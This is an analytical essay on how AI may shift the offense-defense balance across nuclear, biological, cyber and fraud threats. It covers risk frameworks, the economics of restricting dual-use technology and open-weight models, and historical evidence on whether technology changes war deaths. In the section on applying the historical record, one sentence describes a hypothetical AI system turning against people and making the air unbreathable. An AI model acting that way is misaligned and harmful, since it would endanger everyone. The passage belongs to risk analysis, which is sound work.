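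Products of scores are sensitive to the choice of scale and to individual scores, though. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, both products in the table would be zero. If the attacker could steal a finished warhead, raising ease of entry from 1 to 4, the nuclear product would be 640 and nuclear missiles would rank first.

A more serious problem is that a score of 10 isn't ten times a score of 1 in any particular unit. If each point stood for a factor of ten, adding the scores would mean multiplying the quantities they represent. Internet fraud would then be 10,000 times as dangerous as nuclear missiles, which is absurd. It makes sense to multiply measured quantities, such as the number of capable actors, their attempts, their chance of success and the harm per success. The cost ratio and the defender's burden shouldn't be included as extra factors, because they already affect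 the chance of success and the harm.

Even with real quantities, the product is at least as uncertain as its least certain factor. Montague's estimate of how much harder the last step is in biology spans a thousandfold range, so the estimate of expected harm must span at least as wide a range, even if every other factor is known precisely.

Taking the worst score suits someone who cares mainly about avoiding a catastrophe and doesn't trust the other estimates. But it ignores feasibility. An antimatter bomb would get a 10 for harm, even though nobody can make enough antimatter to build one. A better version would first exclude anything no actor could plausibly do, then take the worst score among what remains.

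For most purposes, the columns are better kept separate, because a total score doesn't show which column a measure changes or by how much. A government needs to know this when choosing between, for example, better locks on uranium stores and better payment checks at banks.

### What AI does to the other four rows

AI appears in the table as a technology of its own, but much of its effect is on the other rows. Suppose that AI multiplies the number of capable actors by a, the attempts per actor by b, the chance of success by c and the harm per success by h. Expected harm then changes by a factor of

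a × b × c × h

Because this formula multiplies its factors, modest changes to each can greatly change expected harm. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50 percent, expected harm rises about fivefold. If defenders then use AI to halve both the chance of success and the harm per success, the overall increase is only about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why studying one factor isn't enough to determine whether AI favors attackers. A trial of novices in a laboratory, for example, gives some information about a and c but none about b or h.

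How much each factor changes depends on what AI leaves alone. Both attackers and defenders have obstacles that better software doesn't remove.

| Technology | What AI makes easier | Attackers' remaining obstacle | Defenders' remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Design and planning | Fissile material | Too many places to protect |
| Biological | Finding and applying knowledge | Testing whether an agent spreads | Manufacturing and delivering doses |
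| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws | Well-defended targets | Checking and installing fixes |
| Internet | Writing messages and holding conversations | Getting the money out | Reaching victims who trust the caller |

AI changes the nuclear row least. It may change the internet row most on the attacker's side, because labor was the main cost of the more profitable frauds.

The slow step for defenders is repair in cyber and vaccine production in biology. Both come after the step that AI speeds up most, so spending on them would probably help defenders more than a better AI model would.

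AI can also change a row of the comparison by making existing weapons available to new users. Allen and Chan describe this as making existing military capabilities affordable to a broader range of actors, which mainly affects the cost of entry. Only a few rich countries used to be able to carry out long-range guided strikes. If many armed groups can do so, the world is more dangerous even if each strike does the same damage as before.

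### Frameworks that ask different things

Jonathan Tucker, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons, designed a framework to help governments decide which new technologies to regulate and how. He included only "game-changers," meaning technologies whose misuse would do more serious harm than existing ones could. He pointed out that almost anything can be a weapon and that governments already regulate standard equipment as far as they can.

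That restriction provides a comparison with what attackers can already do, which the seven criteria lack. A chatbot that explains how to pick a common lock is easy to copy and open to everyone, but it adds very little to what people can learn from the library and the internet.

Tucker's framework, which he set out fully in a 2012 book, has two parts. The first assesses the risk of misuse, based on how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, and how much harm could result and how soon. The second assesses how well rules could control the technology (its governability). This depends on whether it consists of equipment or information, how mature it is, whether it merges several fields, how fast it is advancing, and how many countries have it.

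Separating risk from governability helps explain how the five technologies differ. Nuclear weapons are very dangerous but relatively governable, since they require physical material, the methods change slowly, and few countries have them. An open-weight AI model is information that people all over the world can download, and the field moves quickly. Even if the model were much less dangerous than a warhead, a government would have fewer ways to control it. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the framework as flexible because it works at the level of a group, an institution, or a country or region. This matters most for information, which a university or company may be better able to withhold than a customs officer.

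Corsi and colleagues designed their taxonomy for AI alone. It has six elements, each with two dimensions. Most of the elements roughly correspond to one of the seven criteria.

| Element | Dimensions | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Breadth; depth | Scale of output |
| Accessibility and control | Access level; complexity of interaction | Cost of entry |
| Adaptability | Ease of modification; transfer of knowledge to other models | Cost of entry |
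| Proliferation and release | Control over distribution; reach and integration | Cost of replication |
| Safeguards | Technical safeguards; monitoring and auditing | Cost of entry, including the risk of being caught |
| Social and political context | Geopolitical stability; strength of regulation | Partly the speed of defenses |

The criteria can be applied to AI's role in disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that even professionals might believe, but it can also help people spot subtle errors in such advice. Attackers can retrain a downloaded model on false material to get around its filters, and defenders can retrain one to recognize a new kind of propaganda. A developer that offers its model only through a monitored service can detect an unusual volume of requests.

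Nearly every dimension in the example can help either attackers or defenders, so the taxonomy is better at showing how much a model could matter than which side it would help. It also has no counterpart to the cost ratio. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find measurable indicators for the elements, and they suggest mapping the elements as a network to see which ones influence the rest. The taxonomy is more useful than the seven criteria for a company deciding how to release a model, because the company can change most of the taxonomy's elements.

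Neither framework deals with how long an advantage lasts. Todd Harrison, a defense analyst, proposes a test for this in *Asymmetries and their Potential for Enduring Advantage* (2023). It has five factors:

1. How unchangeable the source of the advantage is, with laws of physics at one extreme and technology near the other.
2. How hard it is for the opponent to copy or counter.
3. Whether it works at the level of a single fight or a whole strategy, and whether it is also useful in peacetime.
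4. Whether it builds on other advantages, such as geography.
5. How its effects and costs grow when a country uses more of it.

Harrison applies the test to hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. They are hard to stop, and the Pentagon expected to need 17 years to develop a new defense against them. But their advantage comes from technology other countries can copy, and they cost about a third more than comparable ballistic missiles. Few targets are so well defended and urgent that they require one, so each additional missile is worth less. So a weapon can defeat every current defense and still give its owner only a limited advantage.

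He finds a different pattern in surveillance by satellites and other sensors. Objects will always emit or reflect signals detectable from far away. But almost any country can get such sensors, opponents can hide or send false signals, and additional sensors increasingly duplicate what existing ones detect. Surveillance helps most against a government that depends on secrecy.

Harrison uses asymmetry to mean one opponent's advantage over another, which is different from an advantage for attack over defense. Nuclear weapons gave the United States an asymmetric advantage until the Soviet Union built its own. That advantage then disappeared, although neither side could stop the other's missiles. A technology can therefore keep favoring attackers long after opposing countries have both acquired it.

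With that adjustment, Harrison's first two factors are a useful addition to the table. No law or discovery will remove a pathogen's ability to reproduce, so defenders have to limit the pathogen's spread. A secret software flaw gives an advantage only until somebody fixes it. The near-zero price of email lies in between, because it comes from how people built the system, which they could in principle change. The leading AI companies' advantage over open-weight models is a matter of months. Harrison also warns that his factors don't combine into a single metric, for much the same reasons that the scores above don't.

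### Which dual-use technologies to spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technologies that favor defense and restricting those that favor offense and could cause a catastrophe. This rule depends on both the cost ratio and the scale of output. It is unclear how the rule applies to technologies that favor attackers but can't cause a catastrophe, such as software that writes spam. Ordinary criminal law may be enough for those.

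The rule gives sensible answers for narrow technologies. Air filters and respirators should spread, while instructions for making a pathogen more contagious shouldn't. Applying it becomes harder when nobody is sure which side a technology favors. Let p be the probability that it favors offense, B the total benefit of spreading it if it favors defense, and L the loss if it favors offense. Spreading is worthwhile on average if

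p < B / (B + L)

With a benefit of $100 billion and a possible loss of $1 trillion, the threshold is about 9 percent. A government that was 85 percent sure the technology favored defense should still hold it back, because the remaining 15 percent is above that threshold. Showing that a technology probably favors defense is therefore too weak a test when the possible loss is much larger than the benefit.

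Waiting can be worthwhile even below the threshold. At p = 5 percent, spreading the technology now is worth $45 billion on average. If a year of testing would reveal which side it favors, at the cost of $10 billion in lost benefits, waiting is worth $85.5 billion, because the government would then release the technology only if it favored defense. The argument depends on the release being permanent, as it is for open-weight AI models.

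Waiting achieves much less if somebody else releases an equivalent. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have kept publishing increasingly capable open-weight models despite American export restrictions, and the spread of these models is far harder to contain than that of physical goods. If a foreign equivalent comes out within four months, a country that holds back its own model for a year loses a year of benefits and prevents at most four months of harm. Those months could still be valuable if defenders use them to fix software or build up stocks. The rule works best for technologies that few countries can make, so its usefulness depends partly on the cost of entry.

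A general-purpose technology can favor offense in one field and defense in another, so the rule does not yield a single answer for it. An AI model that is good at biology and programming might help attackers with pathogens and defenders with software. One option is to apply the rule to individual capabilities instead of whole models, for example by blocking answers about dangerous pathogens and leaving the rest available. This works much better while the company controls access to the model, which is a good reason to be more cautious about publishing the weights than about offering the model as a service.

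Restrictions also keep defensive tools from people who need them. A small hospital may have to wait longer for a model than a criminal who can steal or imitate it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject the choice between fully open and fully closed models. Options in between include giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and offering some capabilities only to users with verified identities. Somebody then has to decide who counts as a defender, and large, well-known organizations are likely to come first. If the technology is powerful enough, whoever controls access also gains power over everyone else, and *Superintelligence Strategy*'s rule doesn't limit that power.

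Someone also has to apply the rule, and governments have failed to do so even for nuclear technology. In 2009 GE Hitachi applied to build an American plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. The plant might have been profitable, but its success could have encouraged other countries to try a method that inspectors might struggle to detect. At the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Acton said that nobody in the US government weighed the benefits against this risk. The executive branch and Congress left the matter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which considered only whether the company could protect classified information and granted the license. By 2016 the company seemed likely to abandon the plant, but only because it no longer expected a profit. Acton proposed that any country should have to assess the risk of a new nuclear technology spreading before developing it, much as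 European Union law requires governments to justify new practices that expose people to radiation.

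## Whether history shows technology shifting the balance

People have often expected a new technology to give attackers a lasting advantage, and most of the disasters they feared haven't happened. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes a newsletter about technological progress, thinks this should make people skeptical of similar fears about AI. The argument of Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, has four steps:

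1. Technologies that attackers can use have improved enormously. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and sequencing a human genome about a million times cheaper.
2. Harm has not increased to match. Cyberattacks are still a nuisance rather than a threat to the whole online economy, biological attacks have not become noticeably more common or more damaging, and deaths in war per head of population show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013.
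3. Large shifts in the offense-defense balance are therefore rare, even during technological revolutions.
4. The burden of proof is on anyone who predicts that AI will cause one.

He explains the stability by arguing that attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. If everyone has to do both, a technology that makes attacking easier may not change who has power over whom.

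The evidence from computing that the balance has stayed stable holds up fairly well. Recorded software flaws surged in 2026, but zero-day attacks have not yet risen to match. However, governments keep most of their own hacking secret, so the public record is incomplete. Tabarrok also notes that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the online economy. At that rate, a budget grows almost fivefold in 40 years, so maintaining the balance has required more spending.

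The evidence from gene sequencing is weaker. Reading DNA, which is what sequencing does, was never the main obstacle to a biological attack. If attackers mainly lack practical skill, making sequencing a million times cheaper changes very little. Most of the price drop also came while sequencing was still too expensive for small groups. For example, a group with $50,000 could not afford it at $100 million or at $1 million.

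### What deaths in war measure

The war deaths come from a catalog of conflicts by the political scientist Peter Brecke. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) warns that this record is incomplete, particularly for the distant past and outside Europe. The usual graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large swings look small. In a world of eight billion people, a rise from 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people would mean eight million deaths a year instead of 80,000.

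Cullen (2024) points out in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that even a perfect count of deaths wouldn't measure the offense-defense balance. The global death rate combines every war, and offense may gain in one conflict while defense gains in another. A stronger defense can also make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War.

Fearon found this pattern when he compared two periods of European history. He inferred the balance from how the wars were fought, taking long wars of attrition as a sign of defensive advantage and short, decisive wars as a sign of offensive advantage. From 1648 to 1789, strong fortresses turned most campaigns into a series of sieges. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could expect from his victories was a small frontier town or some land that wouldn't repay its cost. After Napoleon, armies were larger and more mobile,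 and they often won quickly.

| | 1648–1789 (defense favored) | 1815–1913 (offense favored) |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 38,620 |

By this measure, the balance shifted toward offense, while wars became rarer and killed fewer people. The evidence is limited, because the later period had only four wars between great powers, and better diplomacy could also have made wars shorter and rarer. But it still shows that death rates can stay flat or fall while the balance shifts substantially.

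Fearon suggests that rulers fear decisive wars. Suppose two states divide a region, and each values a share x of the territory at √x, so it fears losing everything more than it wants to win everything. If a war gives each state an even chance of total victory or total defeat, its expected value is 0.5, the same as holding 25 percent of the territory for certain. Both states then prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 25 percent to war. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves each with half are equally likely, the expected value of war rises to about 0.57, the same as holding 32 percent. Fewer peaceful divisions now satisfy both states, so they are more likely to fight.

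Deterrence can also hide a shift. In the model by Bressler and colleagues, two states spend more on arms as offense improves, but nobody dies until deterrence fails. People may also avoid building or storing valuable things where they can't protect them. Shops moved online partly because encryption made it safe to send a card number. Without encryption, far less business would take place online, and theft might still be a small share of it.

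Tabarrok makes a similar point in a follow-up essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot a president from half a kilometer away, but the Secret Service responded with an armored car and bulletproof glass. Likewise, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than losing the carrier. He concludes that shifts in the balance lead to new spending on defense rather than more deaths.

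This is a good reason not to predict disaster from the attacker's improvements alone. But it also undermines his earlier use of war deaths, because if defenders usually respond by spending more, deaths would stay flat whether or not the balance had shifted. The extra spending can also be large. A countermeasure that cost $5 billion per carrier would pass his test even though it made each carrier 50% more expensive. Defenders also need time to adapt, which they may not have if a new pathogen spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

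### How much a quiet record can rule out

A catastrophe that happens once in a century on average will often be missing from a record of a few decades. If its chance is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest yearly chance that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest compatible yearly chance | Chance of at least one in the next 20 years at that rate |
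|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 6% | 70% |
| 77 | 4% | 54% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10% |

The third row covers the period since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, during which no two countries have fought a nuclear war. These figures are upper limits, and the true chance could be much lower. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 quiet years. The 600-year row applies only to dangers that existed throughout those centuries, so it provides little reassurance about weapons nobody could have built in 1500.

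The number of actors also matters. In a reply to Tabarrok, the writer gwern points out that at most ten or so governments have ever been able to consider the most extreme nuclear weapons, such as bombs designed to contaminate whole regions for years. Those governments had no practical use for such weapons, but that is weak evidence of what other people would do with them.

Together, the nuclear powers have had the bomb for roughly 500 country-years without a nuclear war between them. By the same formula, the chance that any one of them starts such a war could be as high as 0.6 percent a year. If 10,000 private groups could obtain something equally destructive, and each had one-hundredth of that chance of using it, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 45 percent. The groups are hypothetical, but the calculation shows why restraint by a few governments is weak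 evidence about a technology that is easy to obtain.

Short records also make it hard to show that the deadliest wars have become deadlier, as Cullen originally argued. Vasco Grilo replied that a few extreme wars can easily look like a trend. He quoted Aaron Clauset's 2018 study of wars between 1823 and 2003, which found that the peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Cullen later said that Grilo's reply had moved him away from this claim.

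Grilo also fitted a curve to war deaths from 1816 to 2014 and estimated the chance that a war causes human extinction at about 6 in 100 trillion per year. No such war occurred in those 199 years, but that fact alone is compatible with an annual chance of up to 1.5 percent, more than 200 billion times higher. Grilo's estimate is so much lower because it assumes that a curve based on past wars also describes wars far larger than any of them. He acknowledges that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

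### Why survivors always find a record of survival

For the worst catastrophes, the record is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody is left to study history after extinction. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each have a 1 percent chance of extinction per year, and another 1,000 with a 0.01 percent chance. After 80 years, about 448 of the dangerous worlds and 992 of the safer ones would still have people. Historians in all of these surviving worlds would find that extinction had never happened.

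Philosophers disagree about whether the historians should count their own existence as evidence. If they should, then after surviving for 80 years they should raise their estimate of the chance that they live in the safer kind of world from 50 percent to about 69 percent. They can't learn anything about the risk from having survived if they must take their existence for granted.

The bias is much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive. Historians would know about an engineered epidemic that killed a million people, so the absence of one is real evidence about the risk of such epidemics. It is also some evidence about the risk of extinction, if smaller attacks would normally come before one that could kill everyone. It is less useful if the first successful attack could be the largest.

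A milder version of the bias affects the history of conquest. Cullen notes that stronger societies have conquered or wiped out many weaker ones. An advantage that lasts a few years can be enough, and the losses remain even if other countries later copy the weapon and the global balance returns to normal.

### Whether weapons explain who attacks

Ben Stewart, who also replied to Tabarrok, objects that military history includes well-known shifts. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break their walls, and machine guns and barbed wire helped produce the trench warfare of the First World War. But scholars disagree about how much such changes affected decisions to go to war.

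*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000) examines four major innovations since 1850. Railroads and tanks made armies more mobile, which many scholars thought favored offense, although a railroad can carry a defender's reinforcements as well as an invader's troops. New artillery and small arms, and later nuclear weapons, increased firepower, which they thought favored defense. Lieber concludes that technology can occasionally favor one side, but that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

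This supports Tabarrok only in part. If shifts in the balance have little effect on whether states fight, a steady number of wars doesn't show that the balance stayed the same.

Damon Coletta, reviewing Lieber's *War and the Engineers*, objects that Lieber separates equipment from the way armies use it. Germany had spent years reorganizing its army and experimenting before its tanks helped defeat France in 1940. Fearon draws a different lesson from the same case. Tanks might have favored defense if every army had used them as well as Germany did, as many analysts thought they did on the NATO-Warsaw Pact border in the 1970s and 1980s. The victory of 1940 may therefore show that Germany had an advantage over France rather than that tanks gave attackers one over defenders.

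Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argues that the balance depends more on strategy and tactics than on technology. On a modern battlefield, attackers succeed if they concentrate their forces at one point, use cover, keep the defenders from firing freely and quickly exploit any breakthrough. Defenders are more likely to stop them if they position their forces in depth and keep a mobile reserve. Two armies with the same weapons can therefore get very different results.

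Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, replies that Biddle explains who wins battles, but not why wars start or how common they are. It is also hard to tell how skillfully an army will fight until it has fought. Lynn-Jones accepts that the technological balance is hard to measure, but compares it to inflation, which governments track with an imperfect index. He imagines an exercise in which a defender gets a fixed budget and the attacker's budget rises until the attacker wins, say, 90 percent of the time. Repeating this every year would isolate the effect of new weapons. Nobody has such a series for the past, so historians rely on wars in which skill, geography and politics also changed.

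Offense-defense theorist Stephen Van Evera defines the balance more broadly, including alliances, geography and military doctrine as well as technology, and finds that war was more common when conquest was easier or leaders believed it was. Critics answer that this definition makes the theory nearly circular, because states that form defensive alliances are already trying to prevent war. Lynn-Jones himself suspects that technology may matter only in extreme cases. His best example is nuclear weapons, which make it nearly impossible to conquer a country that can retaliate. Even in that case the evidence is mixed, since the superpowers never fought each other directly but still had an intense arms race.

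These disputes are about governments, which usually have something to lose and can often get what they want without a war. Someone who wants to kill as many strangers as possible doesn't need a favorable balance of power to try. Stewart agrees with Tabarrok that the balance is a poor guide to how often large wars happen, but thinks technology can still matter a great deal for violence by small groups. Another commenter gives the example of rapid-fire guns, which greatly increased how many people one person can kill in a short time.

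### Applying the record to something new

Tabarrok's explanation for stability also works less well for such people. Wei Dai replied that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. David Manheim added that if Tabarrok is right about the past, people should worry more about biology, where this symmetry is missing. A state that uses a contagious pathogen has to protect its own population from it, but a group that wants everyone to die does not. Cullen extends the argument to an AI system that turns against people. If it no longer needed human labor, it could make the air unbreathable without having to defend itself against the same weapon.

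Speed could matter too, even if a technology helps both sides equally. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, and a defense takes 60 days of technical work plus 30 days for people to approve and install it. The defense is ready ten days before the attack. If AI makes the attack and the technical work ten times faster but people still need 30 days, the attack takes 10 days and the defense takes 36, so the defense is 26 days late. History might show no sign of this problem, because the delay was harmless when attacks were slower.

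The historical record is most useful for threats that resemble earlier ones. Fraud, ordinary hacking and drone warfare involve frequent attacks that leave most defenders able to respond, and defenders have repeatedly adapted to such attacks. It is reasonable to expect them to keep adapting unless specific evidence shows that a new tool removes the time or resources they need. A record of war deaths over six centuries is a poor guide to the effects of a new contagious pathogen. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed far more people than European armies did, but a record of war would leave out most of those deaths.

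Tabarrok is right that someone who predicts an unprecedented shift should give reasons for the prediction. But a government doesn't need proof that the shift is likely before taking precautions. In the earlier example, where the possible loss was ten times the benefit, a 10 percent chance that a technology favored offense was enough to justify holding it back. A long record of successful adaptation can lower the estimated chance, but only a record that includes comparable threats could bring it close to zero.
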